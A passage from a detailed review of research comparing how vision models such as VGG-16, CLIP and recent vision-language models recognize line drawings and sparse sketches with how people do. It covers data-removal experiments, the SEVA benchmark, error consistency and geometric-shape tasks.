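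The human scores are very uncertain. Only seven people took part, and each answered five questions per task, so every human score in the table rests on 35 answers. That is too few to conclude that the best VLM is better than people at sparse contours. The 75-point gap on hidden animals is too large to be an accident of sampling, though its size may depend on the question format. In a second experiment, people had to pick out every picture in a grid that contained a given animal. They got only 32% of the hidden-animal grids entirely right, and the three VLMs that Pu and colleagues tested got none. Stronger models have also appeared since the study.

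### What survives of the texture bias

When shape and texture conflict, ordinary ImageNet CNNs do choose the texture more often than people do, as originally observed. They also rely on texture when the two don't conflict. For example, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 20% when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the photographs. The exact shape-bias percentages are much less meaningful, since they change with the background and the list of permitted answers.

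The texture explanation needs revising, because these networks rely on small, local features in general, including the tip of an ear as well as fur. This fits the results from BagNets, the shuffled photographs and the anagrams better than a preference for texture alone. SigLIP and DINOv2 can recognize an animal from the arrangement of its parts, so the reliance on local features depends on the particular network and how it was trained.

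For drawings, the difference between local and configural shape may matter more than the difference between shape and texture. A careful line drawing of a rabbit keeps the animal's local contours, so a network that relies on them could still recognize it. A five-stroke sketch gets most of those contours wrong and keeps little more than the arrangement of the ears, head and body.

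## Do models generalize to drawings, or must they be trained on them?

Singer and colleagues tested VGG-16, a CNN, after ordinary training on ImageNet and found that it did poorly even on careful line drawings. It named 79% of the photographs correctly, but only 14% of the line drawings and 2% of the sketches. People named 97%, 96% and 90%, respectively. Each of the 480 people saw only one kind of picture, so nobody could recognize a sketch by remembering the photograph.

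There were 42 objects, so VGG-16 recognized six drawings (14%) and one sketch (2%). The gap between the network and people is far too large to be chance, but the difference between drawings and sketches could be, because the test is so small. VGG-16 is also old, and later models recognize drawings much better, perhaps because they learned more general representations of objects or because their training data included drawings.

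### Inside the network

Singer and colleagues used RSA to find where VGG-16 went wrong, comparing its dissimilarity tables for photographs, drawings and sketches at seven points in the network. The correlation between photographs and drawings rose through the first four of the network's five blocks of filters and then fell sharply. The correlation between photographs and sketches was lower and fell almost to zero by the next-to-last layer. The tables for drawings and sketches stayed similar to the end.

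The late layers still held some information about what the drawings showed. A linear readout could separate man-made objects from natural ones in both drawings and sketches. A readout trained on drawings also worked on sketches, but one trained on photographs worked on neither, even in the middle layers, where photographs and drawings had similar tables.

Two sets of pictures can have identical tables and still not share a boundary between categories. Suppose that a photograph's representation is $z$ and that the matching drawing's is always $z+c$, where $c$ is the same list of numbers for every object. The distances between the drawings are then exactly the distances between the photographs. A readout that sorts photographs by whether $w\cdot z+b$ is positive or negative will compute, for a drawing,

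$$w\cdot(z+c)+b=(w\cdot z+b)+w\cdot c.$$

If $w\cdot c$ is large, every drawing falls on the same side of the boundary. The real network did not match this pattern exactly, but its drawings and sketches formed a cluster separate from the photographs, and the cluster became more distinct in later layers.

A network can produce similar tables for photographs and drawings even without training. Singer and colleagues ran the same pictures through an untrained copy of VGG-16 with random weights. The correlation between photographs and drawings again rose through the fourth block and then stayed high. Much of the similarity in the middle layers therefore comes from passing a picture through many small filters, whatever the filters are. Training raised the correlation somewhat in a few of the early layers and lowered it in the late ones. The network had learned to separate drawings from photographs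 as a side effect of learning to name photographs.

A network made only of convolutional layers showed the same pattern in a weaker form, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on VGG-16's final layers, where each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer.

### Training on altered photographs and on drawings

If reliance on texture caused the late drop, training on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted photographs whose texture doesn't predict the category, should make the drop smaller. It did, and accuracy on line drawings rose from 14% to 50% with no loss on photographs. Reliance on texture therefore explains a good part of the failure on careful drawings. The retrained network classified six sketches correctly (14%), up from one, but the increase was not statistically significant.

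Another method that needs no sketches makes it harder for the network to rely on small patches. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, were concerned about cases such as sea turtles and tortoises, which a network can tell apart by the sea or the land around them. They attached an extra classifier to an early layer, where it had to name the picture from one patch at a time. They then trained the network to minimize

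$$L_{\text{picture}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{patch}},$$

where $L_{\text{picture}}$ is the error in naming the whole picture, $L_{\text{patch}}$ is the average error of the patch classifier, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network does best when single patches are useless and it has to combine them. AlexNet, trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, named 54% of sketches in a standard test. With the penalty it named 62% to 64%, depending on the version. This gain is what one would expect if reliance on local features is part of the problem.

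Wang and colleagues also created ImageNet-Sketch as a test set, with about 50 drawings for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Singer and colleagues used it for training instead. They retrained only the layers after VGG-16's fourth block on the drawings.

| Viewer | Photographs | Line drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, trained on photographs | 79% | 14% | 2% |
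| VGG-16, trained on repainted photographs | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16, late layers retrained on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

The retrained network classified line drawings as accurately as the original had classified photographs. Since its early layers hadn't changed, the features they had learned from photographs must have been good enough for line drawings. The original network had lacked a way to get from those features to the right label. It learned this from about 50 drawings per category, compared with some 1,300 photographs per category in its first training. After retraining, the retrained layers also organized drawings and sketches more as people do, but photographs less as people do.

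Sketches remained a problem, and Singer and colleagues suggest that the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch may have been too detailed to prepare the network for sparse, distorted ones. Alternatively, recognizing sketches may require a way of processing global shape that networks like VGG-16 lack. The anagram tests support the second explanation, because ordinary CNNs made little use of the arrangement of parts. Telling the two explanations apart would require training a similar network on rough sketches.

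### Earlier evidence for shared representations

Fan, Yamins and Turk-Browne (2018) came close to that experiment four years earlier, in *Common Object Representations for Visual Production and Recognition*. They compared 8,400 sketches by ordinary people, from the TU-Berlin collection, with about 23,000 photographs of the same 105 kinds of object. For the comparison they used a CNN trained on photographs of entirely different categories.

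For each category, they averaged the network's responses to all the sketches and, separately, to all the photographs, then used RSA to compare the two sets of averages. The correlation rose from 0.14 in the first layer to 0.55 in the top layer. A linear readout of the top layer classified 65% of the sketches correctly, compared with 19% for the first layer and about 1% for guessing. Objects that were hard for the network also tended to be hard for a group of 327 people, with a correlation of 0.65.

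Fan and colleagues argue that matching edges might explain why people recognize a tracing, but not why they recognize an amateur's sketch, which gets the sizes and proportions wrong. The poor result for the first layer supports this, since the early layers respond to edges and later layers represented what the sketches and photographs had in common much better.

This seems to contradict the results for VGG-16, in which the similarity collapsed in the late layers. The results differ partly because the networks were given different tasks. Fan and colleagues write that their model could "easily generalize" to line drawings, but they trained its readout on about 64 sketches per category before testing it on other sketches. VGG-16 had to use labels it had learned from photographs. The 65% is therefore more comparable to the results after retraining than to the original 14% and 2%.

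Averaging over 80 sketches may also have raised the earlier study's correlations by canceling out the quirks of individual sketches, whereas Singer and colleagues had one drawing per object. The top layer of the earlier network was chosen for its resemblance to a late stage of the primate visual system, and may correspond to a point in VGG-16 before the final layers specialize in labeling photographs.

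The 65% result may also help explain why retraining didn't help VGG-16 with sketches. Features that a CNN had learned from photographs supported fairly good recognition of amateur sketches once a readout had been trained on similar ones. This makes it more likely that retraining failed because the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch were too detailed, but the networks and sketches differed too much between the studies to be sure.

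### Drawings in CLIP's training data

OpenAI's original CLIP model correctly named 42% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, choosing among 1,000 categories, without training for that test. That score may not show that CLIP can generalize to drawings, because it learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, where drawings are common.

OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, so researchers study the question with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images used to train open versions of CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training photographs. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly named 69% of the duplicated drawings, but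 only 35% of those with no close match.

To test whether close matches explained CLIP's success, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again from scratch. They began with about 200 million LAION images, after deleting repeated ones, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured the similarity $s(t,x)$ of a test drawing $t$ and a training image $x$ by comparing their representations in an existing CLIP model. An image $x$ had to go if, for any test drawing $t$,

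$$s(t,x)>\max_{y\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,y).$$

For example, if the ImageNet picture most similar to a drawing of a rabbit had a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image with a higher similarity to that drawing was deleted. The remaining LAION images were no more similar to the test drawings than the closest ImageNet pictures were.

Removing the close matches from CLIP's training data took out 8.3 million images and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Networks trained only on ImageNet that do equally well on photographs would score about 14%, so CLIP kept about 31 points of its 36-point lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches couldn't explain most of CLIP's success.

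They also pointed out that their method had left other sketches in the training data. When the test picture was a sketch of a dog, it removed very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, chairs and much else, so CLIP had still learned from millions of drawings.

### Removing all the drawings

The next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed drawings altogether, along with paintings, cartoons and other non-photographic pictures, which the researchers call renditions. They labeled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether the images kept fine texture. A photograph with a large cartoon added to it was ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of the collection, and kept only the images that the classifiers were very sure about,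 which left about 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

Even by a strict count, the classifiers found at least 11 million renditions that the 2023 study had left in its most heavily filtered training set. Some of the supposed drawings in the test sets were photographs, so the researchers cleaned those sets too. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-Sketch, they judged 49 to be natural.

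They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. The table shows accuracy on the cleaned test sets, averaged over five collections of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

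Without renditions in its training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The second row is the most useful comparison because the two training sets are the same size and most of the second set comes from the same pool of photographs as the first. Replacing fewer than a quarter of the photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions. On ImageNet-Sketch and a similar test, the model trained on photographs was much closer to ImageNet-trained networks than other CLIP models were.

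Training on more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with random LAION images at several dataset sizes, from 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the models trained on photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate as those trained on random images on most rendition sets. The researchers expect the result to hold for larger training sets, but could not test this at the scale of the largest CLIP models.

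Still, 17.8% is far above chance, which is below 1% on these tests. Some of the remaining ability may come from drawings that the classifiers missed. If just 1% of the 57 million images were not photographs, that would be more than half a million images, and VGG-16 learned to name drawings from only 51,000. The researchers also didn't control which objects appeared in each set. Some objects may appear on the web mostly as drawings, so removing drawings could have removed most examples of them. The unchanged accuracy on photographs suggests that this wasn't a large problem for the tested categories.

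Photographs did make drawings easier to learn. When the researchers added renditions to training sets of different sizes, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Similarly, the features VGG-16 had learned from photographs helped it recognize drawings after it was retrained on some drawings.

### New combinations of object and style

These results leave open whether a model must be trained on drawings of each kind of object. Suppose a model is trained on photographs of cats and dogs, but on drawings of cats only. If it can then recognize a drawing of a dog, it has learned something about drawings in general and can combine this with what it learned about dogs from photographs.

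Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by controlling which styles and categories were in the training data. They trained CLIP models mostly on photographs and added pictures from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same categories as clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and doodles from the game *Quick, Draw!*. All the models below were tested on sketches of the same group of categories. Only the model in the last row was trained on sketches of those categories.

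| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other DomainNet categories | 19.2% |
| Photographs and sketches of categories outside the test | 27.1% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet categories | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of categories outside the test | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

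Training on clip art, paintings and other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, even when the training data contained no sketches. Adding sketches of other categories slightly lowered accuracy, instead of raising it further, when those categories were also possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut of assigning every sketch to a category it had already seen sketched. A model trained on sketches of cats but not of dogs would then label a sketched dog as a cat.

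They tested this by including sketches of things that weren't among the possible answers in the training data, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. These sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch instead of DomainNet, so the comparison isn't exact. But the result closes 70% of the accuracy gap between the model trained on photographs and the one that had seen sketches of the tested categories. This is good evidence that a model can recognize a sketched dog without having seen one before, if it has seen dogs in several other styles and sketches of other things.

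It may also explain why CLIP did so well in the 2023 study. The model was trained without the sketches most like the test drawings but with many others, and it could combine what it learned from those with what it learned from photographs. Kempf and colleagues offer this explanation but say that other factors could have contributed.

The ability had limits. A model named 51% of new *Quick, Draw!* doodles from categories it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from categories it had seen in every style except doodles. The researchers first blamed captions that named the style, such as "a sketch of a dog", which might have encouraged the model to keep doodles separate. When they removed the style from the captions, the model's final representations of doodles became more similar to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the categories it hadn't seen as doodles fell to 0.7%.

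Differences remained in the middle of the network, where the model's representations of doodles were less similar to those of other styles, and fewer of the same neurons were important for recognizing both. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model must share intermediate features between styles to recognize new combinations of style and object. Their evidence is correlational, since they didn't force the model to share features and then test it again. But it does show that a model can learn to name some doodles in a way that barely helps it recognize doodles of other objects.

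### A vision-language model trained on sketches

VLMs usually take their image encoder from a model like CLIP, so they inherit whatever it learned from drawings. Some researchers have found this insufficient and trained VLMs on sketches directly. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) started with LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 VLM with a CLIP encoder. Few collections pair sketches with photographs and text, so the team built a program that cuts objects out of photographs and turns them into sketches, and used it to make more than 30 million.

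Gupta and colleagues first trained the model on 600,000 photographs, each paired with a generated sketch of something in it, to name the sketched object, describe it and locate it in the photograph. They then trained it on particular tasks with 215,000 examples, which included both generated sketches and hand-drawn ones from *Quick, Draw!* and another collection. They kept the TU-Berlin sketches out of training to test the model on an unfamiliar drawing style.

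In one test, models were given a TU-Berlin sketch and a photograph and had to count the objects in the photograph that matched the sketch. On complex photographs, the smaller version of O3SLM was right 30% of the time, compared with 11% for the LLaVA model it came from, 13% for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another test, the smaller O3SLM had to find a photograph of the sketched category among 100, five of which were correct. Its first choice was right for 65% of sketches, while LLaVA's was right for 11%, not much better than the 5% expected from guessing.

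These tests require more than recognizing a sketch, and O3SLM was trained to perform them. The larger version also improved from 13% to 21% at locating objects from a written description alone, so some of its gains must come from training on the task. Leaving out the first stage of training hardly affected counting but made the model considerably worse at finding photographs. The photograph search is therefore better evidence that training on sketches helped the model recognize them.

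The gains were also uneven. When the sketches came from *Quick, Draw!* and the photographs were simple, GPT-4o counted correctly 46% of the time and O3SLM 33%, although O3SLM had trained on such sketches. O3SLM's scores on four general tests of ordinary images also fell by 4% to 8%, somewhat more than the "less than 5%" decrease its makers describe.

O3SLM shows that more training on sketches can help a VLM, but not that it is necessary. The TU-Berlin sketches were new to the model in style, but it had seen many of the same categories in other sketches. The models it beat are also old, and the newer VLMs that Pu and colleagues tested did well on sparse contours. Those newer models probably saw many drawings in training, but their makers don't publish the data, so outsiders can't repeat the removal experiments on them.

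### People have seen pictures too

Comparing VGG-16 with adults was arguably unfair. The adults, who named 96% of the line drawings, had grown up with picture books, cartoons and road signs, while VGG-16 had seen almost nothing but photographs. CLIP's dependence on drawings in its training data may make it more like people, which would fit Goodman's view that people must learn to read pictures.

The boy whom Hochberg and Brooks tested had very little experience of pictures, yet he recognized line drawings that followed an object's contours. A lack of drawings in its training therefore can't be the whole reason VGG-16 fails on such drawings.

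But the boy had also handled solid toys, while the removal studies varied only the style of still images. Those studies show that a model trained on photographs must also train on drawings to do well on them, but not whether a model with richer experience of objects would need to.

Models and people also differ in how much exposure they get. A child who looked at a new picture every minute for 12 hours a day would need almost 50 years to see the 13 million renditions that restored CLIP's accuracy. But models may need far fewer. VGG-16 was retrained on about 50 drawings per category, which resembles the very quick learning that Hertzmann allows for in people.

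People may have to learn to read rough sketches, however, so the 90% that adults scored on the distorted sketches may owe a good deal to years of looking at pictures. For such sketches, it is fairer to compare adults with a model trained on drawings than with one that has seen only photographs.

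## Do models read sparse sketches the way people do?

The SEVA benchmark compares people with 17 models whose readouts were trained on sketches. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on the same kinds of sketch as people did, and whether their answers were uncertain for the same ones.

### Sketches drawn against the clock

Earlier collections, such as TU-Berlin and *Quick, Draw!*, contain both sparse and detailed sketches, but their makers didn't control the level of detail. Mukherjee and colleagues controlled it with time limits. They recruited 5,563 people online and randomly gave each person 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per sketch. Each person drew 16 different objects, after seeing a color photograph of each one with its name. The researchers told them to make each sketch recognizable as that kind of object, to use the photograph only as a reminder of what such objects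 look like, and to leave out backgrounds, arrows and writing.

The objects came from 128 categories, such as lions, banjos and cars, with 16 photographs of each. The collection contains 89,797 usable sketches. People drew more strokes when they had more time, so the time limits changed the level of detail. About 90% of participants drew with a mouse or trackpad, which is harder than using a pencil.

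Next, 1,709 people tried to name a sample of 8,192 sketches, one for every combination of photograph and time limit. About a third of these people had also drawn for the study, but nobody saw their own sketches. They had to choose from a list of 1,854 object names, and a menu suggested matches as they typed. Anyone who was unsure could give up to five guesses. Each sketch received at least 12 judgments.

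| Time limit | Accuracy | Entropy | Semantic neighbor preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

Entropy measures how varied the labels were, and semantic neighbor preference measures how close the wrong labels were in meaning to the right one. When people had more time to draw, others named their sketches more accurately and with less disagreement.

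People's 20% accuracy in SEVA is surprisingly low compared with the study by Singer and colleagues, where people named 90% of the sketches. But a professional artist drew those sketches, and viewers could type any word. In SEVA, accuracy is the correct name's share of all the labels people gave, so someone who offers the right name and two other guesses contributes one correct label and two wrong ones.

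People also understood more than their accuracy suggests. Semantic neighbor preference would be about 0.5 if all labels were equally common, but it was higher even for the 4-second sketches. A person who failed to recognize a lion was therefore more likely to name something related to a lion than something unrelated.

### Where the models agreed with people

The models showed the same overall pattern. With more detailed sketches, they were more accurate, their answers varied less, and their errors were closer in meaning to the right answer.

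The models' accuracy is not directly comparable with people's, however. The readouts could answer only with the benchmark's 128 categories, while people chose from 1,854 and didn't know which 128 were in use. Random guessing would be right 0.8% of the time for a model and 0.05% for a person. The readouts had also learned from other labeled sketches of the same categories, whereas people had only one practice trial.

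Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared which sketches were relatively hard for models and for people. They grouped the sketches by category and time limit into 512 types, such as lions drawn in 4 seconds. A model is aligned with people on accuracy if it does well on the types that people name correctly and badly on those they don't. It is aligned on entropy if its answers vary most for the types that people disagree about, whether or not the most popular answer is correct.

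The models were generally aligned with people to some degree on all three measures. Some matched people's accuracy and entropy better than others, with CLIP among the best, but the models didn't differ reliably on semantic neighbor preference. Models that better predicted which sketches people would recognize also tended to better predict which ones people would be unsure about. On every measure, even the best models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

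Both the agreement and the gap are hard to interpret. Some of the agreement may come from drawing time alone, because a model would resemble people somewhat just by finding 32-second sketches easier than 4-second ones. Some of the gap may come from the different lists of names. If a category has many similar names among the 1,854, people can split their answers among them, but a readout limited to 128 categories cannot. Giving people the same 128 options would show how much of the gap remains.

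Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested CLIP-type classifiers on SEVA sketches without training a readout. The average probability the classifiers gave the right name rose from 17% for 4-second sketches to 37%, 64% and then 75% for 32-second ones. The test covered only six categories, including baseballs, giraffes and guitars, so these figures are a poor guide to how the classifiers would do on all 128. But they show that such models also depend heavily on detail without training on the benchmark's own sketches.

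### Sketches drawn by a machine

If a model represents objects as people do, a program that relies on its representations should keep what people would keep when it can draw only a few lines. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with CLIPasso, a program that uses CLIP to turn photographs into sketches. CLIPasso starts with a fixed number of strokes, each a curve defined by a few points. It then adjusts the points until CLIP's representation of the sketch is as close as possible to CLIP's representation of the photograph. The comparison uses several of CLIP's intermediate layers.

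CLIPasso sketched the 2,048 SEVA photographs with 4, 8, 16 and 32 strokes, and 1,481 people labeled the results. Its sketches were about as recognizable as human sketches of the same categories at the corresponding level of detail.

But two sketches can be equally recognizable and still suggest different things. To compare what people saw in them, Mukherjee and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of labels. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of answers that go to each label, and $M$ is the average of the two, the distance is

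$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}}.$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets of answers are identical and 1 when they share no labels. Suppose half of the viewers call a human sketch "rabbit" and half call it "kangaroo", while half call a CLIPasso sketch "rabbit" and half call it "scissors". Both sketches have 50% accuracy and the same entropy, but the distance between their sets of answers is $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$.

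CLIPasso's most detailed sketches, with 32 strokes, brought to mind much the same things as people's sketches did. The difference grew as the sketches became sparser, and with only a few strokes, CLIPasso's choices about what to keep led viewers to interpret its sketches differently from people's.

This suggests that CLIP and people differ on which features of an object matter most, but other explanations are possible. CLIPasso's four-stroke sketches may have been more or less detailed than the ones people drew in four seconds. CLIPasso's sketches also had to match a particular photograph, while people were trying to convey the category. A person with four seconds to draw a lion might draw a mane even if it is barely visible in the photograph.

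### Errors on individual drawings

SEVA compares types of sketch, so it can't show whether a model and a person fail on the same individual drawings. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested this using error consistency, which measures how much two observers' successes and failures overlap beyond chance. The study compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, now known as the model-vs-human benchmark. For one set, seven people each classified 800 drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

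Most of the models made very similar errors on these drawings, whether they were CNNs, vision transformers or self-supervised models. People's errors also resembled one another, but were quite different from the models' errors.

| Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50 | Error consistency on drawings |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on the same photographs | 0.74 |
| Small vision transformer, trained on the same photographs | 0.67 |
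| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 |
| BagNet, limited to very small patches | 0.31 |

Changing a network's training images altered its errors more than switching to a quite different design did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the training images contain shortcuts that any sufficiently flexible model will learn. The BagNet result fits this explanation, because a network that processes only tiny patches can't use all the same shortcuts.

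A few models trained on much larger image collections were exceptions. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, and the SWSL models, which are CNNs, on 940 million. On drawings, some of these models made errors that were more like people's errors than like those of standard models. They were the first models known to do so.

The size of CLIP's training set can't fully explain its result. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people across the 17 sets, but its errors were much less like theirs than CLIP's were. Better labels didn't explain the result either, since an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images relabeled using CLIP showed little improvement. CLIP had probably also seen many drawings during training.

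Some of the improvement may reflect higher accuracy. On drawings and four other sets where people did better than most models, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted how closely its errors resembled people's. Error consistency can't be high when one viewer is much more accurate than the other, so the highest possible consistency rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's. On the other 12 sets, where many models were already more accurate than people, further gains in accuracy didn't make their errors more like people's.

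Klein and colleagues later added confidence intervals to these results. People do agree with one another more than models agree with people, but the intervals of closely ranked models overlap, so the benchmark can't reliably show which of them is more like people. Newer models have not closed the gap on other kinds of image. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test with heavily distorted images, models trained on web-scale collections had error consistencies with people of 0.15 to 0.45.

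Error consistency does not distinguish between different wrong answers, and a viewer can name a drawing correctly while misunderstanding its parts. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) makes a more detailed comparison by having people and models match points in a photograph to points in a sketch. The better models made predictions more similar to one another's, but they shared systematic biases that people did not have.

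### Simple shapes and drawings made from them

The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch are fairly detailed, but people can also recognize much sparser ones, such as a fish made from an ellipse and a triangle. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues have proposed that people understand such figures using an internal "language of geometry", in which a few basic elements combine according to rules. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) compared this symbolic account with recent vision models on three tasks.

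The first task used 11 quadrilaterals, from a square to irregular shapes. In an earlier experiment, 330 people saw grids of nine shapes, eight of which differed only in size and rotation, and clicked on the odd one out. Pajot and colleagues measured how different two shapes looked by dividing people's success rate by their average response time, so pairs that were easier to tell apart scored higher. They used RSA to compare these scores with distances between the models' representations.

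The symbolic model describes each quadrilateral by 22 yes-or-no properties: which angles are right angles, which pairs of angles are equal, which pairs of sides are equal, and which pairs of sides are parallel. A square has 18 of these properties and a rectangle has 14 of those 18, so the distance between the two shapes is 4. A quadrilateral with none of the properties is 18 away from the square.

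The best networks had a correlation of about 0.9 with people, compared with 0.68 for the symbolic model and a noise ceiling of 0.99. Pajot and colleagues found no useful gain from adding the symbolic model to DINOv3, one of the best networks.

The comparison somewhat favors the networks. The researchers used the layer of each network that best matched people, but weighted all 22 symbolic properties equally because 11 shapes were too few to estimate better weights without overfitting. The result therefore counts more against this version of the symbolic model than against the idea of a language of geometry.

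The second task covered 68 more varied shapes. In another earlier experiment, 125 people had studied a shape for as long as they liked, waited two seconds, and then picked it out from among six. Their choice time showed how difficult each shape was. For a network, Pajot and colleagues estimated the difficulty from the distances $d_i$ between its representation of the target and those of the five wrong options:

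$$\text{distraction}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{1}{d_i}.$$

With this formula, one very similar option raises the distraction more than several vaguely similar ones. If one option is at a distance of 1 and the other four are at 10, the distraction is 1.4. If all five are at 5, it is 1.0, even though the options are closer on average.

The symbolic model instead used the length of the shortest program that could draw the shape, in a simple language with commands such as move, turn and repeat. The best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with people's choice times, after the researchers accounted for how dark each shape was. Adding program length raised the correlation to 0.71, against a noise ceiling of 0.90. The symbolic model did worse than the best networks by itself, but it captured something about the shapes that the networks did not.

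The third task comes closest to recognizing a sparse sketch. It used 24 items, such as a giraffe, a runner and a key, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a figure made of at most ten lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles. For each photograph, Pajot and colleagues ranked the 24 geometric figures by how close their representations were to the photograph's. If the matching figure was closest, its rank was 1. They did the same for the other pairs of formats.

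The best network, a version of DINOv3, had an average rank of 2.2, while guessing would give 12.5. This is a strong result for a network that learned without labels or captions and wasn't trained on the task. But the researchers describe matches between photographs and geometric figures as weaker than those involving line drawings. If 2.2 is an average over all the pairings, as their description suggests, the rank for the hardest pairing is probably worse. The average also doesn't show how often the network ranked the correct match first. It could have ranked the correct match first for 22 items and about fifteenth for two, or narrowly missed first place for many.

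Pajot and colleagues conclude that the networks fell short of people, but they didn't measure human performance on this task. They assumed people would achieve a perfect rank of 1 because people find the figures easy to recognize. Their evidence was a separate test in which ten adults named the figures, and they kept only the figures named with more than 90% accuracy. People would probably match these figures to photographs almost perfectly, but the selection removed the figures on which people might have failed.

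On the first two tasks, the amount of training data predicted a network's similarity to people better than the network's size or design did. On the third, the training method mattered most, with DINO doing best, then CLIP, then ordinary classification. The effects of data and method are hard to separate because the networks trained to classify images had usually learned from the smallest collections. The largest collections also probably contained many diagrams and simple drawings.

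Pajot and colleagues suggest that the networks may lack the ability to draw. The program length in the second task and the geometric figures in the third both relate to how someone would build a picture from parts. A person may understand such a figure partly by imagining how to draw it, while these networks only process finished images. This explanation is speculation, since none of the three tasks tested it.

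### The simplest drawing a model can name

VLMs can name a sketch in free text, without a readout or a list of options. *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity Is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models* (Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) tested six VLMs from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to find the simplest drawing of an object that each could still identify. The objects were 20 concepts from *Quick, Draw!*.

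The researchers took about 50 drawings of each concept and simplified them step by step. The method joins the two ends of a stroke with a straight line and finds the point on the stroke farthest from that line. If the point is within a set distance of the line, the line replaces the whole stroke. Otherwise, the method keeps the point and repeats the procedure on the two parts of the stroke on either side of it. As the permitted distance grows, the drawing loses detail. One drawing of a car went from 48 straight segments to 17, then 12, then 7.

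The measure of simplicity was the fewest segments in any drawing that the VLM named correctly in at least 25 of 50 attempts. At least one VLM could recognize each of the 20 concepts, and the minimum averaged 6.7 segments.

But that result describes the best drawings, and the VLMs usually needed far more detail. They recognized only about 0.3% of the simplified drawings with four segments or fewer, and about half of those with 30 to 69. The original drawings were also unusually easy for machines to recognize, because Freitas and colleagues kept only those that the game's own neural network had recognized.

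Some successes may reflect a tendency to guess common objects. The VLMs were especially good at recognizing houses and televisions, but "house" and "television" were also their most common wrong answers for other drawings. A VLM that calls most boxy drawings "house" will label a very simple house correctly even if it is poor at telling houses from envelopes.

Freitas and colleagues also gave the VLMs the same drawings as text, with coordinates for each line. The VLMs recognized only 12 of the 20 concepts this way and needed 11.5 segments on average. Freitas and colleagues claim in their title that the order of difficulty stays the same between images and coordinates, but they have little evidence for this. Two VLMs had exactly the same order in both forms, but the comparison covered only three concepts for one and two for the other. GPT-4o, with five concepts, showed no correlation.

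The study shows that VLMs can name some very sparse drawings, but it didn't test people, so it doesn't show that VLMs do so for the same reasons as people. Repeating the procedure with human viewers would show whether people and VLMs need the same lines to recognize a drawing.

### Recognizing the parts

A viewer who understands a sketch should also be able to say which parts it shows. Park and colleagues tested this on 23,100 sketches of 300 kinds of object. For each kind, they listed parts that people typically draw, such as the ears and stripes of a zebra, and human annotators recorded which were present in each sketch. They then asked VLMs to do the same.

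GPT-4o was right 85.5% of the time, and the best of the eight open models, Molmo, 81.2%. The study's other figures imply that about 64% of the listed parts were present, so a model could score about 64% by always answering yes, which makes these results less impressive. GPT-4o also had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to screen the sketches. If its caption didn't contain the right name, they discarded the sketch and had someone draw another.

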